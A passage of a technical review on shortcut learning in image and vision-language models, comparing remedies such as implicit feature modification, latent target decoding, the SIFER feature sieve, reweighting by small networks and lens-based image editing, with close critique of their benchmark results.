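The planted digit in that retest comes from Chen, Luo and Li (2021), who built three image sets with competing features in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 by 20 pixels, while the other ranged from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80. They trained SimCLR encoders on these canvases, then took a linear readout for each digit, shown alone.

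At a temperature of 0.2, readout accuracy was 98.7% for both digits when they were the same size. As one digit grew, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.3% at 40 pixels to 87.5% at 50 and 24.9% at 60, compared with about 16.5% for an untrained network. Accuracy on the larger digit never dropped below 98.7%. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 delayed the decline, but accuracy on the small digit was still only 39.9% when the other digit measured 80 pixels. In networks trained with labels, accuracy on the small digit was at least 99% throughout, so the large digit had not simply covered it up.

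In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each image extra channels holding a random binary number, identical in both variants of the image. Just a few bits ruined the readout for the picture itself. Bigger batches, other contrastive losses and a queue of stored negatives did not prevent this. The bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input.

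So few bits suffice partly because each extra bit halves how many negatives share the anchor's number, and the encoder needs the picture only to tell those negatives from the anchor. In a batch of 1,024 images, about 32 others share the anchor's number if it has 5 bits, about one does if it has 10, and almost none do if it has 15. To offset this, the batch would have to double in size with every added bit, and Chen and colleagues point out that it would soon be larger than the data set.

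### A number on the image and in the caption

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, applied this design to captioned photographs, with one encoder for images and another for text. The positive for an image is its own caption, and the negatives are the other captions in the batch. The loss is also computed in the opposite direction, from captions to images.

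Bleeker and colleagues were interested in details that only some captions mention. One caption of a harbour photograph might say that a car is red and another that it stands on a street, and a good embedding of the image should contain both facts. The paper has a theorem that InfoNCE never produces such an embedding, but the proof assumes much of what is in dispute, because it takes the image encoder to keep only what one caption requires. They acknowledge that InfoNCE has no explicit term that compresses information, and training pairs each image with all five of its captions in turn, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

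The researchers used two collections with five captions per image, Flickr30k (31,000 images) and MS-COCO (123,287 images). They gave each image its own six-digit number, overlaid it along the top of the image as MNIST digits, and added it to the end of each caption, so a caption about a baseball player ended in "1 0 1 9 9 2". They picked a new handwritten sample of each digit every time, which stopped the encoder from memorising particular strokes. They overlaid the number after the usual random changes to the image, so cropping could not remove it.

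They trained two models this way. CLIP had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and they fine-tuned it for five epochs. VSE++ is much smaller, and they trained it from scratch for 30 epochs.

The test was retrieval, which means ranking all the captions for a given image and all the images for a given caption. Recall@k is the percentage of queries with a correct answer among the first k results. The *recall sum* adds recall at 1, 5 and 10 for both directions, so its maximum is 600. The standard test sets contain 1,000 images for Flickr30k and 5,000 for MS-COCO, so ranking at random would score about 3.2 on Flickr30k and 0.6 on MS-COCO.

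### Scores without the number

When the test pairs also carried numbers, both models reached the maximum recall sum of 600. Without the numbers, CLIP scored 436.2 on Flickr30k, compared with 543.5 for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ordinary pairs. On MS-COCO it scored 149.4, compared with 447.5. VSE++ dropped from 409.0 to 3.4 on Flickr30k and from 363.8 to 0.7 on MS-COCO, which is no better than guessing. CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so the training had damaged its existing ability to match images with captions.

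Two controls make it unlikely that the digits merely degraded the images or captions. In the first, Bleeker and colleagues put the number only on the images or only in the captions, where it could not help with matching. CLIP's scores did not drop. VSE++'s scores dropped slightly when the number was in the captions, mainly on MS-COCO.

In the second control, the researchers drew each pair's number at random from a range of n bits, so several pairs in a batch could share a number. With zero bits, every pair had the same number, and CLIP did as well as it did without numbers. As n grew, scores rose on test pairs with numbers and fell on test pairs without them, eventually reaching zero for VSE++.

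These scores measure what the models use for matching, but their embeddings may contain other information. Removing the number also gives the encoders a kind of input that was absent from training. Putting the same number on every test pair would have kept the format familiar while making the number useless for matching, and a linear readout for objects in the images would have shown whether the embeddings still contained any image content. Still, a VSE++ model that had learned much about the photographs would probably have scored above chance.

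### Latent target decoding and implicit feature modification

Bleeker and colleagues then tried two remedies. *Latent target decoding* adds a second task for the caption encoder. A small decoder takes the caption's embedding and predicts the vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate language model trained to represent sentence meaning, assigns to the same caption. This is hard to do from an embedding that holds only the number, so the caption encoder has to keep information about the content. The image encoder has no such task and benefits only indirectly, because its embeddings have to match those of the captions.

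They implemented it in two ways. One simply adds the reconstruction loss to InfoNCE. The other sets a bound η on the reconstruction loss and minimises

InfoNCE + λ(reconstruction loss/η − 1),

where the weight λ rises for as long as the reconstruction loss exceeds η. Simple addition worked best for CLIP and the bound worked best for VSE++.

This method leaves the number in place and requires the encoder to represent something else too. It also brings in outside information about which features matter, since Sentence-BERT has already learned to represent the meaning of sentences. The paper does not specify whether the target caption includes the number. If it does, the second task partly rewards the encoder for keeping the number.

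The other remedy was implicit feature modification, the small margin on the similarities described in the previous section, applied in both directions with ε between 0.05 and 1. Each remedy has its own InfoNCE runs for comparison, and the table gives both sets. All the models in the table were trained with numbers and tested without them.

| | InfoNCE, first runs | Latent target decoding | InfoNCE, second runs | IFM |
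|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 436.2 | 463.6 | 436.7 | 495.2 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 3.4 | 274.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 149.4 | 223.4 | 159.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For CLIP, IFM recovered about 55% of the lost performance on Flickr30k and 26% on MS-COCO. Latent target decoding recovered about a quarter on both. Its 27-point gain on Flickr30k is the least certain of the four CLIP results, because the three InfoNCE runs used to calculate it had a standard deviation of about 12 points.

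IFM left VSE++ at chance on both collections, whereas latent target decoding recovered two thirds of the performance lost to the shortcuts on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO. The best bound on MS-COCO was 0.01, the tightest that Bleeker and colleagues tried, so a tighter one might have done better.

The methods' results also differed when the training pairs had no numbers. Latent target decoding raised VSE++'s scores by 10.6 points on Flickr30k and 6.7 on MS-COCO, while IFM lowered them by 8.6 and 4.1. Neither method changed CLIP's scores much.

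They chose ε and η by validation score. A model that uses the numbers scores close to 600 on any validation pairs that contain them, so the choice presumably relied on pairs without numbers, which somebody facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

### Why a unique number is harder to remove than a colour

IFM improved every readout on Trifeature, where the easy feature was colour. Colour alone only partly solves the matching task. Trifeature has ten colours, so in a batch of 256 images, about 25 of the 255 negatives share the anchor's colour. An encoder that represents only colour, with a similarity of 1 between images that share it and 0 between images that don't, can't distinguish those negatives from the positive. At a temperature of 0.1, its loss is log(1 + 25), or about 3.26. If the encoder also learned shape, only two or three such negatives would remain and the loss would fall to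 about 1.3. The standard loss therefore already favours learning a second feature, and a method only has to help training find it.

When each number is unique, there are no such negatives. The loss is log(1 + 255e⁻¹⁰), about 0.01, so learning about the photograph could barely lower it further. IFM with ε = 0.05 raises the loss to about 0.03, but the encoder can lower it again by spreading the numbers further apart.

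A larger ε would not change this. The number determines the image, so an encoder could in principle compute any loss-minimising arrangement of embeddings from the number alone. This holds for any loss that depends only on the embeddings, including IFM's. Latent target decoding differs because its target comes from the caption's meaning, and an encoder could match that target from the number only by memorising which number went with which content.

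IFM may have helped CLIP by preserving features the model already had. CLIP began with good features for image content, and the margin keeps up the training signal on pairs that the model already matches well. VSE++ had no comparable knowledge of captioned images to preserve. This explanation would fit the results, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the two models also differ in size, architecture and length of training.

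### Is so extreme a shortcut a fair test?

A critic could object that the task doesn't reward the encoder for learning what the test measures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists "perfect shortcuts", which are present in all samples, among the cases where mitigation methods fail. Most of the shortcuts people worry about are also much coarser. The metal tag on a chest X-ray helps to identify the hospital, which thousands of scans share, so in that respect it is more like one of Trifeature's colours than a serial number.

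The experiment with n bits is a fairer model of such cases because it weakens the shortcut step by step, but Bleeker and colleagues tested the two remedies only with unique numbers. IFM might well do better when 20 or 30 pairs in each batch share a number, and its results on Trifeature give some reason to expect that.

However, ordinary captions can be nearly unique identifiers even when no one has planted a shortcut. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) describes a model that embeds sound recordings and text together. Adding a large amount of recorded speech to its training data raised its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion in a voice from 34.8% to 21.1%.

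Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. Almost every caption in that set described a different scene, so the model could match a clip of a man yelling near ducks to its caption by recognizing only the ducks. Training on 7,442 clips in which actors spoke the same twelve sentences in different moods raised accuracy to 50.8%.

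To check this explanation, Tonmoy kept the 29,428 recordings and replaced their 25,392 distinct captions with 16 that described only the tone of voice. Emotion accuracy averaged 31.0% over three runs, compared with 22.1% for the original captions. Grouping clips with similar captions into the same batch had no such effect, because the captions still differed in small ways. Tonmoy concedes that the new captions come close to ordinary emotion labels. The gain was also only about two points on a second test with improvised speech. Still, the experiment supports the idea that an encoder can ignore a feature named in every caption if the pairs can be told apart by something else.

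The planted number is an exaggerated version of a real problem. The VSE++ results are good evidence that IFM cannot make an encoder learn content that the matching task doesn't require, but much weaker evidence about a shortcut with only a few possible values.

### Multi-stage training, newer theory and the lack of a retest

The multistage method of Zhang and colleagues, which draws each image's negatives from its own group, would probably struggle with unique numbers too. Each group must be large enough to fill a batch, and every image in that batch would still have a different number. The method needs a shortcut that many images share, such as the digit class in CIFAR-MNIST.

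Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, using 12 million image-text pairs with no planted shortcut. They kept the text encoder fixed, tuned the last six blocks of the image encoder in three further stages, and joined the outputs of all three stages to the original model's. They tested the result on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically despite a visible difference, such as whether a rabbit faces left or right. The average score over nine kinds of difference rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for the larger of two CLIP models and from 19.3% to 24.4% for the smaller.

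The gains were uneven. For the larger model, accuracy on colour and appearance doubled from 40.0% to 80.0%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Each kind of difference seems to have only 15 test pairs, judging by the steps between scores, so the score for any one kind can change a lot by chance. The comparison also lacks a CLIP model tuned for as long on the same data with ordinary negatives, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the choice of negatives.

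A more forceful option, *feature dropout*, trains on images altered so that the features the encoder currently relies on no longer work. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the readout for the photographs in CIFAR-MNIST to 0.78, far above both SimCLR and IFM. But compared with SimCLR, it lowered the digit readout from 0.98 to 0.86 and the colour readout on Trifeature from 1.00 to 0.78. Unlike the multistage method, it doesn't keep a separate encoder that preserves the old features.

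Later theoretical work has moved towards changing the loss itself. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) discusses the two propositions by Robinson and colleagues and attributes the problem to InfoNCE's requirement that embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. The paper proposes relaxing this requirement with unbalanced optimal transport, which matches two distributions but lets some of the mass go unmatched.

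Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace InfoNCE altogether. Their loss is

−log tr[(W + λI)⁻¹B],

where W measures how much the embeddings of two variants of one image differ, B measures how much the embeddings of different images differ, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Minimising it favours features that vary a lot between images and little between variants of the same image.

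They prove a guarantee for an encoder with d outputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose d features are clearly more stable across variants than all the others. If the encoder can represent these features and training finds the best solution, a linear readout can recover all of them exactly. If training stops short of that solution, the error has a bound that grows as the gap in stability shrinks.

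This guarantee also fails with a unique number. Any feature an encoder could compute from the number is perfectly stable across variants, and with thousands of numbers there are far more than d such features. That leaves no gap between the best d features and the rest, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the number alone could fill all the outputs.

The paper's experiments are small. In one simulated run, the new loss reached 85.3% accuracy and SimCLR reached 58.0%, but the obstacle was random noise rather than a shortcut. On blood samples from 24 leukaemia patients, the new method classified 18 correctly and SimCLR 16.

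A limited search of recent preprints found no 2025 or 2026 paper that repeats the test with planted numbers for IFM or latent target decoding. Wu and colleagues mention IFM as an earlier remedy but left it out of their comparisons, and Tonmoy discusses both IFM and the multistage method without running either.

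## The feature sieve: erasing early features inside the network

Contrastive encoders train without labels, so a method like IFM cannot identify which features predict the classes used in a later task. When a classifier trains with labels, a second network can test which features at any layer already predict the label, and training can then erase those features. Tiwari and Shenoy use this idea in their feature sieve, SIFER.

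The feature sieve is based on the assumption that features needing little computation appear in a network's early layers, spread through the later ones, and keep the network from developing harder features. If so, erasing them early should force the later layers to use other features. Its developers concede that simple, early and spurious features overlap less neatly than this suggests.

### Training and erasing in turn

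SIFER attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main network. The auxiliary network predicts the label from that layer's output.

On ordinary batches, both networks train on the labels. The main network updates all its layers to minimise the usual classification loss. The auxiliary network minimises its own classification loss, but its gradients stop where it joins the main network. It can therefore only use the features the main network has already computed, and can't train the layers below to produce more of them.

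At regular intervals, the training program adds an erasing step. It freezes the auxiliary network and updates only the part of the main network below it, so that the auxiliary output moves towards equal probabilities for all n classes. If pₖ is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class k, the *forgetting loss* is

L_f = −(1/n)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

The loss has its minimum, log n, when every pₖ equals 1/n. For the six classes of BAR, the benchmark of actions in typical places, this minimum is about 1.79. If the auxiliary network gives 0.95 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others, the loss is about 3.85. The gradient with respect to the raw score of class k is pₖ − 1/n, which does not depend on the true label. The update therefore lowers the score of the class that the auxiliary network favours and raises the scores of the rest.

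Equal probabilities are a better target than wrong answers, because the lower layers could make the auxiliary network wrong just by swapping how they encode two classes, which would keep all the information.

Even so, a uniform output shows only that this auxiliary network can no longer detect the feature. The lower layers may have encoded colour in a new form that the frozen network cannot detect. Alternating between training and erasing offers some protection, because the auxiliary network resumes training on the next batch. If it learns to detect colour again, the next erasing step targets the new form. Meanwhile, the main classification loss favours keeping colour, since it still helps classify the training images. How much of the feature survives depends on the balance between the two losses.

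### Position, depth, weight and interval

The *position* of the auxiliary network determines how much computation the main network has done before the erasing starts. Tiwari and Shenoy mostly used ResNet-18, an image network with four groups of layers, and attached the auxiliary network after the first, second or third group. The *depth* of the auxiliary network, between 1 and 9, determines how much further computation it can do itself, so a deeper one can find and erase more complex features.

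The *forgetting weight* multiplies L_f and controls how strongly each erasing step changes the lower layers. The *interval* is the number of batches between erasing steps, from 10 to 90. Another weight controls how strongly the auxiliary network trains on the labels.

The table lists the values the search selected for four collections of photographs. CelebA contains celebrity faces, NICO contains animals in varied surroundings, and ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

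| Data | Position | Depth | Auxiliary training weight | Forgetting weight | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on in-distribution images | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 70 |
| BAR, tuned on OOD images | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| CelebA | 2 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| NICO | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 70 |
| ImageNet-9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 70 |

The forgetting weight varies by a factor of 25, so there is no obvious default for a new data set. Tiwari and Shenoy choose the settings by validation accuracy. They argue that this makes SIFER at least as good as standard training, because the search includes the option of forgetting nothing, but their search range for the forgetting weight starts at 0.1 rather than zero. The larger problem is that the argument applies only to data like the validation set, which may contain the same shortcut as the training images.

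### Coloured digits and collages

Tiwari and Shenoy first tested SIFER on handwritten zeros and ones, with every training zero in red and every training one in green. They tuned it on validation images with random colours, so settings scored well only if the network learned to use the digit's shape. On test images with random colours, SIFER reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for standard training. When they randomised the shape instead, standard training reached 92.2% but SIFER only 58.1% (with a standard deviation of almost 11 points), because SIFER had made the network rely on shape and largely ignore colour.

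They then reversed the validation set, keeping the colours and randomising the shapes. The same algorithm now produced a network that used colour, scoring 99.6% with random shapes and 52.4% with random colours. Tiwari and Shenoy present this as a way to control which feature a network uses, and it works on these digits. But the training images were the same both times, so the validation set alone determined whether the network used colour or shape.

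The second test used the CIFAR-MNIST collages, which pair a zero with a car and a one with a truck. The table shows the results when Tiwari and Shenoy tuned SIFER to use the vehicle. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | SIFER | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Digit randomised, vehicle intact | 62.4% | 58.1% |
| Vehicle randomised, digit intact | 48.9% | 100% |

SIFER did remove the digit, since the network could only guess once the vehicle was random. But the network hardly learned the vehicle. Its score of 62.4% is about four points above standard training, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, whereas a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Without the digit, which was enough to solve the task, the network would presumably do badly on unaltered collages too, although the paper's table has no score for them.

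The baseline figures also need some caution. In the results table, standard training scores exactly 49.20 ± 2.60 in one row for the digits and one row for the collages. The value 58.14 also appears twice, with different standard deviations. These repeats may be coincidences or copying errors.

Linear readouts from a larger network, ResNet-50, were more encouraging. With standard training, the vehicle was partly readable in the early layers and became harder to read in the later ones. With SIFER, the digit became harder to read early in the network, and the vehicle became easier to read in the upper layers. These results are compatible with the poor accuracy because readouts don't measure which features the classifier uses.

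The forgetting loss may itself have hindered learning, because it acts against anything the auxiliary network can use to predict the label. Once the digit is gone, the easiest remaining evidence is some property of the vehicle, and the next erasing steps will start to remove that. The coloured digits are an easier test, since telling a zero from a one is very easy even without colour.

### What the photograph benchmarks compare

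The results on photographs look much better. The table compares SIFER with standard training and with the best other method Tiwari and Shenoy list in each case.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Best other method | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on OOD images | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| BAR, tuned on in-distribution images | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| CelebA hair colour, conflicting examples | 52.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
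| NICO animals | 75.9% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

The 88.7% on NICO came from a method that searches for a better architecture, and Tiwari and Shenoy consider a direct comparison with it unfair. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ImageNet-trained networks get wrong. The ImageNet-A row shows how well networks trained on ImageNet-9 classify them.

On all of these benchmarks, SIFER started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A gain over standard training therefore measures the sieve's effect only if the standard network was also pretrained on ImageNet. It was for two of the baselines. The 51.9% on BAR and the 52.5% on CelebA match the figures of Nam and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 with torchvision's pretrained weights, which normally come from ImageNet.

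Tiwari and Shenoy don't say what weights the network that scored 35.3% on BAR started from. Its score is more than 16 points below that of Nam and colleagues' pretrained network. Another baseline in the same group, which appears to be standard training after self-supervised pretraining, reached 60.9%. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) uses an ImageNet-pretrained network for BAR because the training set is so small. The 35.3% network most likely started from random weights, in which case much of SIFER's 30-point lead over it comes from pretraining.

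A fairer estimate compares SIFER's 65.8%, achieved without OOD tuning, with the pretrained network's 51.9%, which gives a gain of about 14 points. This is still rough because the two networks were trained with different optimisers and the baseline varied widely between runs.

Tiwari and Shenoy gained another 6.3 points by using OOD data, 20% of the BAR test images (about 131), to choose the settings. They don't specify whether they left those images out of the final score. This gain is nearly three times SIFER's lead over the next best method in that group.

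*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* shows how much a method's lead can depend on the baseline. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, beat standard training on BAR by 11 points in its original paper, but by only 0.3 points on the version of BAR with 1% conflicting training images, where standard training does much better. Tiwari and Shenoy mention that methods that reweight conflicting images typically add 1% of them from the test set to the training data, so some scores in their own BAR comparison may also come from different training sets.

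SIFER's largest gain over a pretrained baseline is on CelebA, at 35.5 points on conflicting examples such as blond men. These make up only 0.8% of the training images. However, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings by accuracy averaged over every combination of hair colour and gender, which requires a gender label for each validation image. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that they used no knowledge of the spurious attribute. The baseline score also comes from Nam and colleagues, who tested on CelebA's validation split, while SIFER's score comes from the test split. The best other method trained without gender labels reached 87.2%, within one standard deviation of SIFER.

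The ImageNet-A result does not depend on OOD tuning, since the validation images came from ImageNet-9 and included no conflicting examples. The main concern is the starting weights, because SIFER's network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains ImageNet-9. The 24.9% baseline seems to come from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), since the two papers give identical scores for another network in the same table. Tiwari and Shenoy don't state what weights those networks started from.

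Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan later trained their own standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet-9 and measured 32.6% on ImageNet-A. Compared with that baseline, SIFER's gain is about 7 points instead of 15. Comparisons between papers are only approximate here. *RC2020 Report* (2021), which tried to reproduce the 2019 paper, had to rebuild its nine-class subset because the exact original was not available. SIFER's 97.8% on ImageNet-9 itself is less informative, because it comes from the validation split that Tiwari and Shenoy used for tuning.

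None of the benchmark tables identifies a control network with the same pretrained weights, optimiser and tuning budget but no erasing step. A brief preprint search for the method's name found only the original paper, though a replication could exist under another name.

### Down-weighting images that a small network masters

SIFER treats a feature as simple if a small network can read it from an intermediate layer. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, use a separate small network that works directly on the images. They reason that hard problems rarely have trivial solutions, so anything a very small network can master is probably a shortcut.

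This suggests a check for shortcuts in a data set that needs little computation: train a small network and see whether its accuracy is suspiciously close to a large one's. When colour revealed the answer in a set of handwritten digits, a linear classifier reached 97.0% accuracy and a 56-layer ResNet reached 99.9%. The ResNet trained on these coloured digits scored only 38.4% on ordinary ones.

The warning is hard to see from those two scores alone. The same two networks reached 90.8% and 99.6% when trained and tested on ordinary digits, so the shortcut narrowed the gap from about nine points to three. Without the uncoloured data, someone would not know what gap to expect. The signal was much clearer on small photographs from 200 classes, where giving each class its own artistic style raised a tiny network's accuracy from 8.5% to 70.1%.

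To train a large network that avoids the shortcut, Dagaev and colleagues first train the small one. If it gives probability p(y|x) to the correct label y of image x, the image gets the weight

w = 1 − p(y|x)

Training divides each image's weight w by the sum of the weights in the batch, then multiplies the large network's loss on that image by the result. Suppose a batch has four images, and the small network gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.50. The two easy images then get about 2% of the total weight each, and the other two get 43% and 53%.

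The team tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. They put a shortcut into 30% of the training images, either a short coloured line in the corner or a faint noise pattern. The small network had one convolutional layer with four channels. A simple classifier using its weights could tell images with the coloured line from the others with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 70.0% using weights from a full-size network. Since 70% of the images had no shortcut, calling every image normal would score the same, so the full-size network's weights were useless for this purpose.

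When the large network was trained on images weighted by the small network, it did about equally well whether the test images had the right shortcut, the wrong one or none. With ordinary training, it did much worse when the shortcut was wrong. The benefit tended to be smaller for pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, perhaps because the small network could then learn real differences between the objects and also down-weight useful images. Dagaev and colleagues give no reliable way to choose the small network's size.

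Learning from Failure ran into the same difficulty with full-size networks. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. Each image's weight for the other network is

W = L_B/(L_B + L_D)

where L_B is the biased network's loss on the image and L_D is the other network's loss. To keep the first network biased, they train it with the loss (1 − pᵠ)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is 0.7. This multiplies the usual gradient by pᵠ, so images that already fit the shortcut have more influence. On the coloured digits with 1% conflicting examples, the method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. When they trained the biased network with the ordinary loss instead, the result was 49.9%. An ordinary full-size network also learns some of the intended feature, and its mistakes then no longer pick out the right images.

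Weighting whole images works only if some of them lack the shortcut. In the collages, every image contains a digit that reveals the correct label. If the small network gives every correct label a probability of 0.98, all the weights are equal, and dividing them by their sum makes training the same as standard training. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that future methods could suppress parts of an image's information instead of the whole image, which is close to what SIFER does inside the network.

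### Penalising agreement with a simple model

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, also train a small model first, but then penalise the main model for making the same mistakes. They do not change the images or their weights. They call a model simple if it is much less complex than the models that normally do well on the task, and a feature simple if a simple model can learn it effectively.

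They checked the idea on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A shallow network identified the background with 78.4% accuracy but the type of bird with only 60.4%. When they trained it to name the type of bird in pictures where background and bird usually matched, it scored 93.3% in training but 54.9% on test pictures where the two were unrelated, evidently because it had learned the background.

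Let S be the simple model's answer, M the main model's answer and Y the label. The main model minimises its usual loss plus λ times the *conditional mutual information*,

I(M; S | Y) = Σ p(y) Σ p(m, s | y) log [ p(m, s | y) / (p(m | y) p(s | y)) ]

The outer sum runs over the labels y and the inner one over all pairs of answers m and s. The result is zero if, among examples with the same label, one model's answer gives no information about the other's. Conditioning on the label is necessary because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right, so the loss would otherwise penalize accuracy.

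Suppose that 90% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, and the simple model recognises only those. Among waterbirds, the mutual information between the two models' answers is 0.325 nats if the main model gives exactly the same answers as the simple one, but zero if the main model is right about 95% of the waterbirds on each background. The main model can therefore remove the penalty while becoming more accurate.

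Yes-or-no answers have no useful gradient, so Vasudeva and colleagues replace them with a steep but smooth function of each model's predicted probability. With two classes, the resulting penalty is zero exactly when the two models' smoothed answers are uncorrelated within each class. Smoothing also helps when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. If two models never make a mistake, their yes-or-no answers have zero mutual information given the label, however they reach those answers. The smoothed penalty can still be positive if the models are confident about the same examples, although it would shrink toward zero if both became almost certain about everything.

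Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a result for a linear model with two noisy features, one with a stable link to the label and one with an unstable link. The simple model can use only one feature, and it picks the unstable one because its signal is stronger. Capping the mutual information at ½ log(1 + c²) forces the main model's weight on the stable feature to be at least σ₂/(cσ₁) times its weight on the unstable one, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels of the stable and unstable features. With σ₁ = 1.5, σ₂ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, this lower bound is about 33. If the stable feature had the stronger signal, the simple model would pick it, and the penalty would push the main model away from it.

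The clearest gain is on a two-class version of coloured MNIST. In training, colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time, but in the OOD test it matches only 10% of the time. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can score at most 75%. The penalty raised OOD accuracy from 16.4% to 68.9% but lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 88.6% to 69.2%.

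The journal version, Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), also reports a test similar to the hospital problem in the pneumonia study. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at a hospital not in the training set. The penalty raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong, reached 78.0%. On ImageNet-A, the penalty raised accuracy from 32.6% to 35.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

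The choice of simple model matters here too. On Waterbirds, a linear model was too weak to pick up the background, while a pretrained ResNet learned both the background and the bird. A shallow convolutional network worked best. It raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 72.6% to 84.3%, though average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 88.6%.

The penalty's advantage over Just Train Twice also shrank between versions of the paper on one measure. Both versions report how often a network classifies by shape instead of texture when the two conflict. In the 2023 version, which used a ResNet-50, the penalty raised this figure from 38.6% to 51.8%, and Just Train Twice reached 45.8%. In the 2024 version, which used a ResNet-18, the penalty raised it from 31.0% to 40.2%, and Just Train Twice reached 39.9%.

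On CelebA, the penalty raised accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 47.2% to 75.3%. But Vasudeva and colleagues describe the method as not very effective there, since Learning from Failure reached 77.2% and Just Train Twice 81.1%. They think this is because gender is not much simpler than hair colour. A shallow network identified gender with 88.3% accuracy and hair colour with 84.3%, a far smaller gap than between background and bird.

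If they are right, simplicity alone probably doesn't explain SIFER's large gain on the same data. A sieve that selects features by simplicity would have been almost as likely to erase hair colour as gender. Choosing the settings by accuracy for each combination of hair colour and gender would have favoured networks that had erased gender.

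## Editing the training images and learning from both versions

The feature sieve erases a feature inside the network, where nobody can see what was removed. Another option is to edit the pictures before the network receives them. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) does this with a small image-to-image network called a *lens*. The lens slightly alters each picture and learns to make the result as hard as possible for the main network. The method assumes that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for the lens to find and spoil.

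Minderer and colleagues worked without human labels. They trained their main network on a *pretext task*, one whose answers a program can generate. In the rotation task, for example, the program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to predict the angle. Ideally this requires recognising objects, but if a photograph has a watermark, the network can infer the angle from the orientation of the text.

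### Two opposed objectives

Let f be the main network, g the lens, x an image, y its pretext label and ℓ the loss on one image. The main network minimises

Σ ℓ(f(g(x)), y)

while the lens minimises

−Σ ℓ(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ ‖x − g(x)‖²

The last term adds up the squared changes to all the pixels. Without it the lens could return a blank picture, and with a very large λ the lens would hardly change the image. In a second version for classification tasks, the lens pushes the main network towards the class to which that network currently assigns the lowest probability.

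A feature that the lens erases may be useful later. For example, someone might want to train a watermark detector, even though watermarks don't help identify a dog's breed. Minderer and colleagues therefore trained the main network on both the original and altered pictures in all but one task. For later use, they ran each picture through the main network with and without the lens and joined the two sets of features.

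### Results with planted and natural shortcuts

The first test used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the rotation task. Minderer and colleagues added one of two clues to the images' orientation: a small arrow, or a shift between the colour channels that imitates the colour fringes cameras produce. They measured how accurately a linear readout could classify the objects into ten categories. The lens raised accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8% with the arrow and from 19.3% to 73.5% with the colour shift. A network trained on images without these clues reached 81.8%.

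The gains were much smaller on ordinary photographs. The researchers trained networks on ImageNet with four pretext tasks: rotation, matching altered copies of one image ("exemplar"), locating one patch relative to another, and reordering nine shuffled patches ("jigsaw"). The table gives the gains over standard training, in percentage points, for recognising objects in ImageNet and scenes in another collection, Places205.

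| Pretext task | ImageNet, lens features only | ImageNet, both sets joined | Places205, lens features only | Places205, both sets joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Exemplar | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Patch location | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

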